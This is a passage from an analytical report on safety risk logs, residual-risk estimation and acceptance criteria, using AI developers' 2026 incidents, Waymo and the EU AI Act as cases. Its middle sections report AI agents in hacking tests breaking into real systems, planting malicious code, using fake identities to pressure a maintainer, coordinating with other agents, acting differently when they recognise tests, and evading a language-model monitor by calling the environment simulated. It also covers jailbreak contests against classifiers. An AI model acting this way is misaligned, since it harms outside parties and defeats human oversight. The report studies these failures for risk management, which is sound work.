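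The February report had rated this risk "very low but not negligible", largely because of the classifiers. It listed the exemptions for vetted users and described regular tests that sent identical prompts to Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and Anthropic's own environment to check that the same content was blocked "across all surfaces". But Anthropic had not considered that the risk could arise on the human-feedback platforms, and prompts sent by other routes could not reveal what was missing there. Anthropic also expected periods with the classifiers down to be rare, but on these platforms one had by then lasted about nine months. A list of the places where a model runs can be incomplete, just as a list of hazards can.

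After learning of the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent through the platforms in those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately test a model's defences. Staff read all the remaining 62, plus a random 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations covered subjects with both harmful and legitimate uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world danger, partly because most of the conversations were short.

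This is fairly good evidence that nobody obtained serious help, but it depends heavily on Sonnet 5's accuracy, since a conversation it misclassified would have gone unread. The sample from the exercises is also small. Finding nothing concerning in 30 of the 378 conversations is compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as about 35 concerning ones in the whole group.

Anthropic nevertheless corrected its earlier rating, and now assesses the risk that its models posed in February as low instead of very low. That was the right thing to do even after a clean review. The February rating was an estimate of what could happen with the classifiers running, and on part of the traffic they were not running. How large the correction should be is harder to judge. The 133 million exchanges give the size of the gap, but to find *c* one would need the number of dangerous attempts to expect there and elsewhere.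 (The August report also raised the rating for misaligned models from very low to low, for separate reasons.)

The company draws a less comfortable conclusion too. It now thinks it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us". This may seem odd, since Anthropic has closed the gap and ought to be safer than before. But the discovery is also evidence about how well the company keeps track of its own systems. Suppose that a careful process leaves a gap of this kind one time in ten and a careless one nine times in ten, and that an observer was at first 80% sure that the process was careful. After the discovery, the observer should be only

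(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 31%

sure of it. Closing the gap removes one fault, and whatever else a careless process let through is still there. Mowshowitz shares this worry, and is struck by how long such mistakes last and how large they grow. If someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, he would assign a good chance to their having gone around them rather than through them.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic published these failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps, and no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. That is not a sound basis for ranking the companies, because a developer that has reported no gaps may have none or may not have looked.

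### Three claims about every safeguard

ISO 14971 includes checks on whether a safeguard is in place and whether it works. A safeguard can pass both without running everywhere it is credited in the hazard log, and the Anthropic case is a good argument for adding a third check to cover this.

| Claim | Evidence for the dosing tool's hard limit | Evidence for a misuse classifier |
|---|---|---|
| It exists | The released software contains the limit | The developer has built the classifier and put it into service |
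| It runs everywhere the log credits it | A test overdose entered on each ward triggers the limit | A test prompt sent by every route to the model, internal ones included, triggers the classifier |
| It works where it runs | The limit blocked 400 of 500 test overdoses | Skilled attackers try to get past it and mostly fail |

Strong evidence for one row is not evidence for the others. Anthropic pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for each new, general method of getting past its classifiers, and by February more than 100 of them were active in an average month. This is a serious test of effectiveness, but the hackers work on a version of the model that the company sets up for them, where the classifiers run. They could fail for years without anyone learning whether the classifiers also run on the human-feedback platforms. OpenAI says its Safeguards Reports explain how it will design strong safeguards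 and verify their effectiveness, and an internal group then uses the reports to assess the residual risk. Coverage could be addressed under either design or verification, or left out of both.

The claim that a safeguard exists can also go out of date. When Anthropic first described its protections against biological misuse in May 2025, it listed offline monitoring, a slower check of conversations after they have taken place. By February 2026 it had de-emphasised this monitoring because the results had not been useful enough to act on. Anthropic stated the change openly, but if an organisation winds down a safeguard quietly, nobody may remember which of the 150 entries in a log still depend on it.

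### Hazards that safeguards create

The hospital can compare the clots the dosing tool's hard limit causes with the bleeds it prevents. The limit cuts the expected number of serious bleeds from 0.5 to 0.1 a year, a reduction of 0.4. Suppose it also blocks 40 necessary high doses a year, and one in 200 of the resulting delays leads to a serious clot. That adds 0.2 clots a year and cancels half the gain. At one in 100, the limit would do as much harm as good. The bleed and the clot still need separate entries in the log.

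For classifiers, the equivalent is over-blocking, which is severe when dangerous requests are rare. If 100 out of ten million biology questions are dangerous, a classifier that catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks only 1% of the others will stop 99 dangerous questions and about 100,000 harmless ones. Some of the harmless ones will come from doctors, or from people trying to understand a test result.

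Anthropic thought Claude Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, so it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model, Opus 5 (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier that blocks queries, and in its tests the number of biology queries sent to Opus 5 fell by about 85%. Queries about professional biology research and drug development mostly remain blocked.

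The classifier now intervenes 85% less often, but that figure should be reported with a second one for the dangerous requests that now get through. Anthropic says only that the new version still "generally" responds to harmful and dual-use content. Its view of the trade-off had also changed during the year. In February it had not extended its classifiers to novel biological weapons, and it gave the harm to beneficial research as a reason for hesitating. With Fable 5 it accepted much of that harm, presumably because the model could do more damage. A safeguard that was too restrictive for last year's model may be justified for this year's, so the log should record which model the decision was about.

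Sending a query to a weaker model without telling the user creates a new hazard. A doctor who mistakes the weaker model's answer for the stronger one's may trust it too much, and a researcher may publish a false conclusion about what the stronger model can do. There is some case for secrecy, because an attacker learns from every visible block. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic at first obscured when Fable 5's safeguards were applied, which angered AI researchers, and that the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

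Over-reliance is harder to notice than over-blocking because nobody complains about it. The original estimate for the dosing tool was based on prescribers rejecting some of the wrong doses themselves. Once they know that the software has a hard limit, they may read less carefully. If twice as many of the smaller overdoses then get past them, the limit leaves 40% of the initial risk instead of 20%, and the expected rate before the pharmacist's check is one serious bleed every five years instead of one every ten. The pharmacist may also assume that an order is probably fine if a doctor has signed it and the software has passed it. Each of them is relying on a layer that has weakened because of the others. Testing the limit on its own would not reveal this, because it would still block 400 overdoses in 500.

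Reducing one of these problems can make another worse. The usual response to over-blocking is to exempt people with a good reason, as Anthropic does for vetted life scientists, but every exemption leaves some use outside the classifier's coverage. The entries for over-blocking and misuse should therefore refer to each other, so that whoever grants more exemptions also has to recalculate *c*.

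## Evidence that the reduction is real, before and after release

The hospital could calculate its residual risk because it had counted the overdoses stopped and missed in tests. For the worst harms, the analyst usually has only a test or a period of use in which nothing went wrong, and has to work out how low a rate of harm that record can support.

### The rule of three

Suppose a harmful event has the same probability *p* in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no event in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%, since a clean result would be rarer still at any higher rate. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

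*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. It gives the upper limits quoted earlier for the Nairobi clinics: 3/67 is about 4.5% (4.4% without the approximation), and 3/4,693 is about one in 1,600.

Showing that a rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without an event. If one event occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, so the tester needs 4.7 million trials. With two events, the tester needs 6.3 million.

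The hospital's limit of one serious bleed in twenty years is one in two million recommendations. To show that it meets this limit, it would need six million recommendations without a bleed, or sixty years of use, and it cannot wait that long. It can get an answer sooner by counting overdoses that reach a patient, which are more common than the bleeds they cause. If one overdose in 20 causes a serious bleed, the limit is equivalent to one overdose a year, and three years without any would be enough. The result then depends on the 1-in-20 figure, but doctors can check that against other patients on the drug.

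A safe system can still fail this kind of test. If overdoses reached patients at half the permitted rate, the chance of three years without one would be only 22%. At the hospital's expected rate of 1.1 a year, it would be under 4%. To prove within a reasonable time that it meets a limit, a hospital has to keep its rate well below that limit.

### What counts as a trial

Automated testing makes it feasible to run three million prompts, but they may amount to far fewer trials. Suppose software generates them by putting different names and numbers into 3,000 templates. If the model treats all versions of a template alike, the test effectively contains 3,000 trials, and the limit is one in 1,000. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the 1,000 versions of each template reduces the effective number of trials to 3,000,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.1), or about 30,000, and the limit is then about one in 10,000.

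Runs of an AI agent can influence one another. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times using seven models with open internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent posted public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these, so their runs were not independent of that agent's run.

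The trials must also resemble real use. Before the break-ins it disclosed in July, Anthropic had never tested models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The models in those incidents worked for 10 to 34 hours per run. A million more short, solvable exercises would have lowered the calculated limit without testing the dangerous situation.

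Attackers make the problem worse because they look for prompts that testers missed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a public contest from November 2026 in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of AI models. They succeeded 157,308 times (2.8%). The success rate was 0.3% for the most resistant model and 11.4% for the least resistant. At 0.3%, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

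Attempts by one person are not independent either. Only 1,179 of the contestants (26%) succeeded at least once, and they averaged 133 breaks each, which suggests that people who found a method kept using it. A rate per attempt therefore understates the danger from a skilled attacker and overstates the danger from most others. The share of people who succeed within a given time is probably more useful for a hazard log than the rate per attempt.

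Results also stop applying when the developer changes the model. In a simulated exercise based on one of the July incidents, Anthropic measured how often its models took a severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code or deceiving a person. The rate was 22% for Claude Opus 4.7, 39% for Opus 4.8, 82% for Mythos 5 and 31% for Opus 5. A developer could not have predicted the Mythos 5 rate from the two before it. An automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these are not rates for ordinary use.

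The hardest assumption to check is that a model behaves the same in a test as outside it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic thinks. The usual fear is that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. Mythos 5 gave some evidence of this kind. It was more willing to admit that its actions might have done harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answers. But recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. This may explain some of the 31% for Opus 5, since that model acted harmfully only after calling the environment simulated.

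Anthropic and AISI both found that the newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from training, but may not if it came from awareness of being tested. More runs of the same test cannot show which explanation is right, because both predict the same results.

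### When finding nothing is evidence

An audit that finds no fault is good evidence only if it would probably have found one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a serious fault, and an audit would catch the fault 80% of the time. Assume too that the audit never raises a false alarm. A clean result then leaves a probability of

(0.05 × 0.2) ÷ (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) = 1.0%.

If the audit would catch the fault only 30% of the time, the same clean result leaves a 3.6% probability that the fault is present, hardly lower than before the audit. This figure depends as much on the starting probability as on the audit's detection rate.

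| Chance that the audit catches the fault | Fault remains, if 5% likely at first | Fault remains, if 30% likely at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 30% |
| 30% | 3.6% | 23% |
| 80% | 1.0% | 7.9% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

Repeating a weak audit helps if each repetition has an independent chance of finding the fault. Two such audits, each with a 30% catch rate, bring the 5% down to 2.5%, and four or five match one audit with an 80% catch rate. If all the audits miss the same faults, the later ones add nothing.

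A review can have low power simply because it covers too few transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that before July the company generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact. The company eventually found seven runs in which a model had broken into real systems. If it had read one transcript in 20 at random (an invented figure), even perfect reviewers would have had only about a 30% chance of finding any of the seven.

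The developer therefore has to measure how well the audit detects faults, most directly by planting one and checking whether the audit finds it. Anthropic did something like this when it deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on 80 flawed exercises that could be passed by cheating. It then tested this model and eight normal ones in a simplified recreation of an incident in which OpenAI's models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The altered model attacked in 38% of runs, and the normal ones never did.

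This shows that the test can detect a strong tendency to attack, but it is much weaker evidence that the test can detect a slight one. The margin of error around the 38% is consistent with about 50 runs. If each normal model also had 50 runs, then by the rule of three its true attack rate could be as high as 6%, and a model that attacks in 1% of runs would have had a 60% chance of showing no attacks in the test. Mythos 5 was among the models that never attacked in this scenario, even though it took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs in the other scenario.

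A monitor that works on one kind of misbehaviour can fail on another. Anthropic ran its offline monitor, which checks records of model activity afterwards, on the July incidents. It flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, which led the monitor, itself a language model, to treat it as simulated too. When Anthropic showed the monitor only Mythos 5's actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. A catch rate measured on Opus 4.7 would have greatly overstated how well the monitor detected misbehaviour in the more serious Mythos 5 incident.

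### Searching for a fourth incident

Anthropic audited its past runs for break-ins, and its first result was wrong. In July, after reviewing 141,006 runs, it reported three incidents. In a follow-up letter, the office of US congressman Greg Casar asked which models and kinds of evaluation the review had covered, and whether the company could affirm that there were no other incidents.

The first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, because it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

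The second search is much stronger evidence than the first because it covered more and found all four known cases. But four cases are a small test. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would find all four about one time in 20. The known cases may also have been easier to find, since Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

Outside reviewers can only catch faults in what they can see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review for METR as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Reviewers working this way can find a bad inference, but they are unlikely to discover a batch of transcripts that nobody at the company has scanned.

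A test can also have too little statistical power to distinguish a harmless difference between two models from an important one. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for stopping when it met a legitimate obstacle and one without them. Staff found the version without the exercises more usable. It did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic chose on usability and released it. The company now calls this a mistake and thinks the missing exercises probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

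### Evaluations that models have outgrown

Developers often argue that a model is safe because it cannot do something dangerous, and they cite tests it fails as evidence. This argument weakens as scores rise. Eventually the model solves nearly every task and the evaluation is *saturated*, meaning that further gains in ability barely change the score.

Suppose a test has 50 tasks. One model has a 98% chance of solving each, and its successor has a 99.9% chance. Their expected scores are 49 and 49.95, a difference that chance could easily hide, although the successor fails one-twentieth as often. The successor might be far more capable on long projects, where a single error can ruin the result. A saturated test is therefore no longer a reason to believe that a model isn't dangerous, though it doesn't show that the model is.

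The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic kept its rating of "low" for the risk from automated AI research, but with less conviction because its best task-based evaluations had saturated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR based this on extensive non-public data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

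Measuring the speed-up directly is closer to what people worry about than testing with a set of practice tasks, but it gives less warning because the effect has to appear before anyone can measure it. A developer that wants early warning needs to write harder tests before models solve nearly all of the old ones, which can happen quickly in cybersecurity. Anthropic began cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with 40 capture-the-flag challenges. Its tests for Mythos 5 included finding previously unknown vulnerabilities.

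Scores can also bunch at the bottom of the scale. All eight normal models scored zero in the Hugging Face simulation, so that test could not rank them and would not detect an improvement in the next model.

### What one event shows

With 150 small risks in a log, some harm is likely even if every rating is right. One harmful event should change a rating less if the rating was already well established.

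Suppose an analyst is 90% confident that a harm has a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 1 in 20. The harm occurs in the first year. The probability that the higher rate is correct becomes

(0.1 × 0.05) ÷ (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.001) = 85%.

The analyst should now expect the harm with a probability of about 4% next year, up from 0.6% before the event. But if long experience with similar systems had made the analyst 99.9% confident in the lower rate, the higher rate would have only a 5% probability after the same event. One event can greatly change a guess but barely affect a well-supported estimate, so the log should record whether each rating was a guess or a well-supported estimate.

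Confidence takes much longer to recover than to lose. The event multiplied the odds of the higher rate by 50, because it was 50 times as likely at that rate. A year without an event reduces those odds by only about 5%. On this evidence alone, the analyst would need 78 years without an event to regain the original 90% confidence. In practice, the analyst regains confidence by finding the cause, fixing it and testing the fix, which produces new evidence about a changed system.

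A single event can refute a claim that something cannot happen. If the log lists a test environment as having no route to the internet, one confirmed connection shows that the entry is wrong.

### The incidents in cybersecurity tests

The July incidents showed that a claim of this kind was false. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

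It was less clear what the incidents showed about the models. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. It was also cautiously optimistic because the most recent of the three models had stopped once it realised that a target was real.

By September, Anthropic had withdrawn the first conclusion and weakened the second. It restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its run and edited the evidence the model saw. Stronger evidence that the environment was real hardly changed the model's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same results without the earlier context, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic now sees two faults in the models' behaviour,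 biased reasoning and recklessness, and regrets relying so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

The encouraging case, too, changed when it was repeated. The model had stopped attacking in the original run, but it kept attacking on most restarts. A single outcome was therefore a weak basis for either optimism or alarm.

UK AISI's exercise gives a rate for similar behaviour, but under very different conditions, since it deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. AISI found 19 actions beyond the limits of the test in 10 of its 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI's investigation found no resulting harm. One of the 10 runs used an OpenAI model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the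 UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the other nine were among 43 runs of Mythos 5.

That is 21% of the Mythos 5 runs. Anthropic's first review had found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, which is nearly 5,000 times lower. The two figures are compatible because Anthropic's total includes many models and exercises, and Anthropic counted only break-ins, while AISI also counted failed attempts. But someone who took the lower figure as "the rate at which Claude attacks real systems" would have expected far fewer attacks than AISI found. A log entry should give the rate for the conditions it describes and how often those conditions arise.

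Anthropic changed its practices without waiting for a precise rate. It stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review and found signs that models might have reached the internet. Before resuming them, it added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It asked its partners to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, confirm that each challenge is solvable and state what is out of bounds. Prompts should also instruct the model not to use the internet, whereas the old ones stated that it had no access.

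This was the right order, because the measures are a small burden compared with the harm of an attack on an outside company, and several would make sense under either explanation of the incidents. There is still little evidence that they work. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the incidents, but it built those monitors after studying the incidents. They could be much less reliable at catching a kind of escape that nobody has seen yet. A better test would use planted faults that the monitors' designers have not seen.

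### Waymo's freeway pause

According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept running on city streets. Fortune also reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

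The freeway incident is consistent with the 82% reduction, since it involved no injury crash and happened after the period the analysis covers. It could still be important, because an average over all driving can hide a problem in a small part of it. Suppose that 5% of the comparable human injury crashes happen on freeways (an invented share). Waymo's cars could then have twice the human rate of injury crashes there and still have 82% fewer overall, provided they had about 92% fewer everywhere else.

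The analysis is also less informative about deaths than about injuries, which are common enough to count over 270 million miles. By the rule of three, even a record with no deaths over that distance would show only that the rate is below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is roughly the rate on American roads as a whole.

The cars run on shared software, so several entering the same closure may reflect one mistake and should not count as separate pieces of evidence. The number of cars still matters because it shows how one fault can endanger many vehicles at once.

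Keeping the cars off freeways while leaving them on city streets fits this evidence well. In risk analysis terms, it narrows the intended use to the part where the record is presumably strongest. But if the 82% reduction applied equally to freeways, the pause would be putting some passengers at greater risk, because they would now be making the same trips with human drivers. That possibility is a reason to investigate quickly and to set out in advance what evidence would justify a return to freeways.

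### When to reopen a closed entry

Closing an entry means that someone judged the risk acceptable on the evidence available at the time. In *Reducing Our Ignorance*, Holloway and Johnson list open problems in software safety, including how to recognise when real use has violated the design's assumptions badly enough to create new hazards. They mention an argument that anti-lock brakes encouraged drivers to brake later and harder. If an entry had stated the assumption that "drivers will brake as they did before", someone could have checked it.

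The cases from 2026 suggest several events that should reopen an entry, some of which involve no harm at all.

| What has happened | Case | What to look at again |
|---|---|---|
| The harm, or a near miss | A maintainer refused an AI agent's malicious code | The estimate, and how much depended on one alert person |
| An accident somewhere else | OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review two days later | Whether the same route is open here |
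| The system has become more capable | AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models | Whether the old reasons for acceptance still hold |
| The maker has changed the model or its training | Anthropic released the version of Mythos 5 without the extra exercises | Every result from an earlier version |
| An assumption has proved false | The test environment had internet access | All entries that relied on it |
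| The evidence has worn out | Anthropic's research evaluations saturated | What else supports the rating |

UK AISI's experience is a good argument for deciding in advance what will trigger a review. AISI acknowledges that it did not revisit its judgement about internet access quickly enough as models advanced. Each new model, taken alone, may not have looked like a reason to stop and reconsider. If the judgement had expired with each new generation of models, AISI would have had to review it each time.

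Where there are counts, the trigger can be a number, but its power to detect a failure needs checking too. The hospital expects 1.1 overdoses a year to reach patients. It might decide to reopen the entry if there are five in a year, which would almost never happen by chance. But if the pharmacists stopped checking altogether, an average of two overdoses a year would reach patients, and the count would reach five in only about one year in 19. A trigger of three would respond in about one year in three, but would also give a false alarm roughly every ten years. Neither trigger is good enough by itself, so the hospital should also send the pharmacists planted test orders, as it did in its audit.

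An absence of blocked overdoses can also trigger a check. The hard limit should block about eight overdoses a year. If it blocks none for six months, either the tool has probably improved or the limit has stopped working, because at the expected rate the probability of a gap that long is only about 2%. Nobody will file an incident report about the gap, so the log has to name the person who checks for it.

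## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

The hospital expects its dosing tool to cause one serious bleed in about eighteen years. Its limit is one in twenty years, so the tool narrowly fails. The same tool, with the same evidence, could pass under a different acceptance criterion. The table applies the five criteria in common use. It uses two invented figures: prescribers working without the tool caused one serious bleed in ten years, and the tool prevents one serious clot every four years.

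| Criterion | Question for the dosing tool | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Does it cause at most one serious bleed in twenty years? | Fails |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Would any further safeguard cost grossly more than it is worth? | Depends on the price of the next safeguard |
| As far as possible | Has the hospital added every safeguard that would lower the risk? | Fails, because a second pharmacist would catch more |
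| No worse than a comparator | Does it cause no more bleeds than prescribers did alone? | Passes |
| Benefit outweighs risk | Does it prevent more harm than it causes? | Passes |

### Limits, comparators and benefits

A fixed limit is the easiest criterion to check, and it protects patients no matter how profitable the product is. But somebody has to choose the number and state its unit. A limit of one bleed in twenty years per hospital allows each patient half as much risk at a hospital that uses the tool 200,000 times a year as at one that uses it 100,000 times. A limit also gives the hospital no reason to improve a tool that already meets it. And a small difference in risk can reverse the verdict, even though the hospital's own range for the dosing tool, one bleed in 10 to 40 years, falls well on both sides of the limit.

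Comparing a system with whatever it replaces avoids the need to invent a number for acceptable risk. Waymo, for example, compares its cars with human drivers. But a bad comparator makes a bad product look good. Some harms also have no counterpart in the old way of working. For example, a faulty update could overdose a whole ward in one night, which no single careless prescriber would do. The standard can also drift if each product is compared with the previous one. If ten successive AI models were each 5% riskier than the last, each would look about as safe as its predecessor, but the tenth would be 63% riskier than the model that preceded the first.

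Weighing benefit against risk takes account of the people who would suffer without the product. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) repeats an example from guidance on ISO 14971 about an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with an electric current. A manufacturer could make the unit safer by reducing its power until it no longer worked, but nobody would benefit. However, when the benefit is large, this weighing can also lead people to accept a risk that would be easy to avoid. The dosing tool would still pass if the hospital abolished the pharmacist's check, since one bleed every ten years is less harm than one clot every four years.

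### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law has long used the standard "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under this standard, people may generally omit a safeguard only if its burden would be grossly disproportionate to the risk, as Fraser and Bello y Villarino explain.

Suppose an AI developer faces a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a £100 million harm, which is an expected loss of £10,000 a year. A safeguard would cut the chance to 1 in 50,000, reducing the expected loss by £8,000 to £2,000 a year. An ordinary cost–benefit test would justify spending up to £8,000 a year on the safeguard. ALARP multiplies that limit by a *disproportion factor* to favour safety. With a factor of 10, the developer should be willing to spend up to £80,000 a year.

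A second safeguard that halved the remaining risk would avert only another £1,000 a year and justify spending £10,000. The developer can use these falling returns to decide when to stop adding safeguards.

The answer is sensitive to the inputs. If the initial chance of harm was actually 1 in 1,000 and the safeguard cuts it in the same proportion, the justified spending rises to £800,000. With the original figures and a factor of 2, it drops to £16,000. Some risk managers use a larger factor for larger risks, which Fraser and Bello y Villarino think would suit AI because some of its possible harms are improbable but very grave. The worst of these, such as human extinction, have no agreed price to use in the calculation.

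The hospital gets a clearer answer from the same method than it did from its limit. Having a second pharmacist recheck all 100,000 orders, at three minutes each and £40 an hour, would cost £200,000 a year. If the second check caught 45% of the overdoses that still get through, it would prevent about one serious bleed every 40 years. At £200,000 per bleed, the check is worth about £5,000 a year, or £50,000 with a factor of 10. That is still less than it costs, so the hospital can refuse it. The hospital could instead recheck only the 5,000 orders for patients with failing kidneys, for £10,000 a year. If a third of the remaining overdoses occur among those patients, the smaller check is worth £1,650 a year, or £16,500 with the factor. That is more than it costs, so the hospital should add it. The expected rate then falls to one serious bleed in 21 years, which also meets the fixed limit.

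In the sample log entry, the hospital dismissed "a second pharmacist" without considering a check on only some orders. ALARP is useful mainly because it makes people look for the next safeguard and estimate its cost. At a factor of 5, however, the hospital could have refused the smaller check too, and it cannot calculate which factor is right.

The criteria also work better together. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator for workplace safety, generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, it requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The upper limit protects people even when reducing their risk would be expensive, and ALARP leads to further reductions below that limit.

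### "As far as possible" and the first draft of Article 9

Reducing risk "as far as possible" sounds stricter than ALARP, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe what happened when European regulators took the phrase literally for medical devices. The standard ISO 14971 had treated it as similar to ALARP, which allows cost to count. The European Commission objected in 2010, and the 2012 European edition of the standard excluded economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about when manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to keep the cost analysis in a separate document, and manufacturers who did so still weighed costs, but reviewers could no longer see how.

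The current medical device regulation defines "as far as possible" less strictly, requiring manufacturers to reduce risks as far as they can without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it borrowed the phrase for Article 9 but left out the definition.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino called the result unworkable, because a provider can always add one more safeguard. They expected that providers would in fact stop at the "state of the art", which in practice may mean whatever large companies do. If industry practice sets the legal standard, competition can lower it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino give the example of Google, which announced in January 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it would accept, to keep up with OpenAI.

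They concede that "as far as possible" has some value in signalling that regulators will not tolerate recklessness, and that a test of reasonableness gives companies room to favour themselves. But they argue that companies will weigh costs anyway, so the law should make them do it openly and give extra weight to safety. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments and suggested ALARP as a possible compromise.

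### What Article 9 now requires

The European Commission's *Article 9* reproduces the current text from the consolidated version of the Act as of 27 July 2026. Providers must reduce risks until the relevant residual risk of each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The table compares this text with the two earlier versions.

| Point | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Text in force |
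|---|---|---|---|
| The judgement | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Reduction through design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
| Outside involvement | None | Experts and external stakeholders, when relevant | None |
| Risks to identify | Known and foreseeable | Known and reasonably foreseeable | Known and reasonably foreseeable |

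Parliament therefore won the change to "technically feasible" but failed to secure "reasonably", the role for outsiders, or an explicit duty to weigh safeguards against the system's benefits. Legal scholars disagree about whether providers may count costs under the final wording. "Technically feasible" on its own suggests not, since an expensive safeguard can still be feasible. But Article 9 also refers to "appropriate and targeted" measures and an "appropriate balance" in applying them, which would make little sense if cost never mattered.

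Feasibility doesn't settle acceptability either. A provider could do everything technically feasible and still have a system that is too dangerous to sell.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, proposed limiting the duties to the risks "most likely to occur". This limit, which would have excluded rare catastrophes, is not in the final text. The final text does keep another of the Council's limits, under which Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Read literally, the article excludes any risk that nobody can reasonably reduce, so such a risk is never tested for acceptability, even though it may be the best reason not to release the system. A careful provider would still include such risks in the overall judgement.

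The legal scholar Jonas Schuett analysed the draft paragraph by paragraph and supplied working definitions for terms it left undefined. He reads the duty to identify foreseeable risks as covering any that an investigation could detect, so under his reading a provider can't excuse a gap in its log by saying it never looked. Schuett also suggested extending the duties to organisational risk management, meaning how a company arranges and supervises this work. The classifier gap on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms is a good argument for that, because the organisation failed rather than the classifiers.

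In practice, the provider usually judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, though Article 9 does not specify who should. Under the Commission's proposal, most providers would certify their own systems, with outside certification in some cases. Fraser and Bello y Villarino found no significant difference on this point in the rival drafts.

### The dates and the draft standard

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in recruitment or law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

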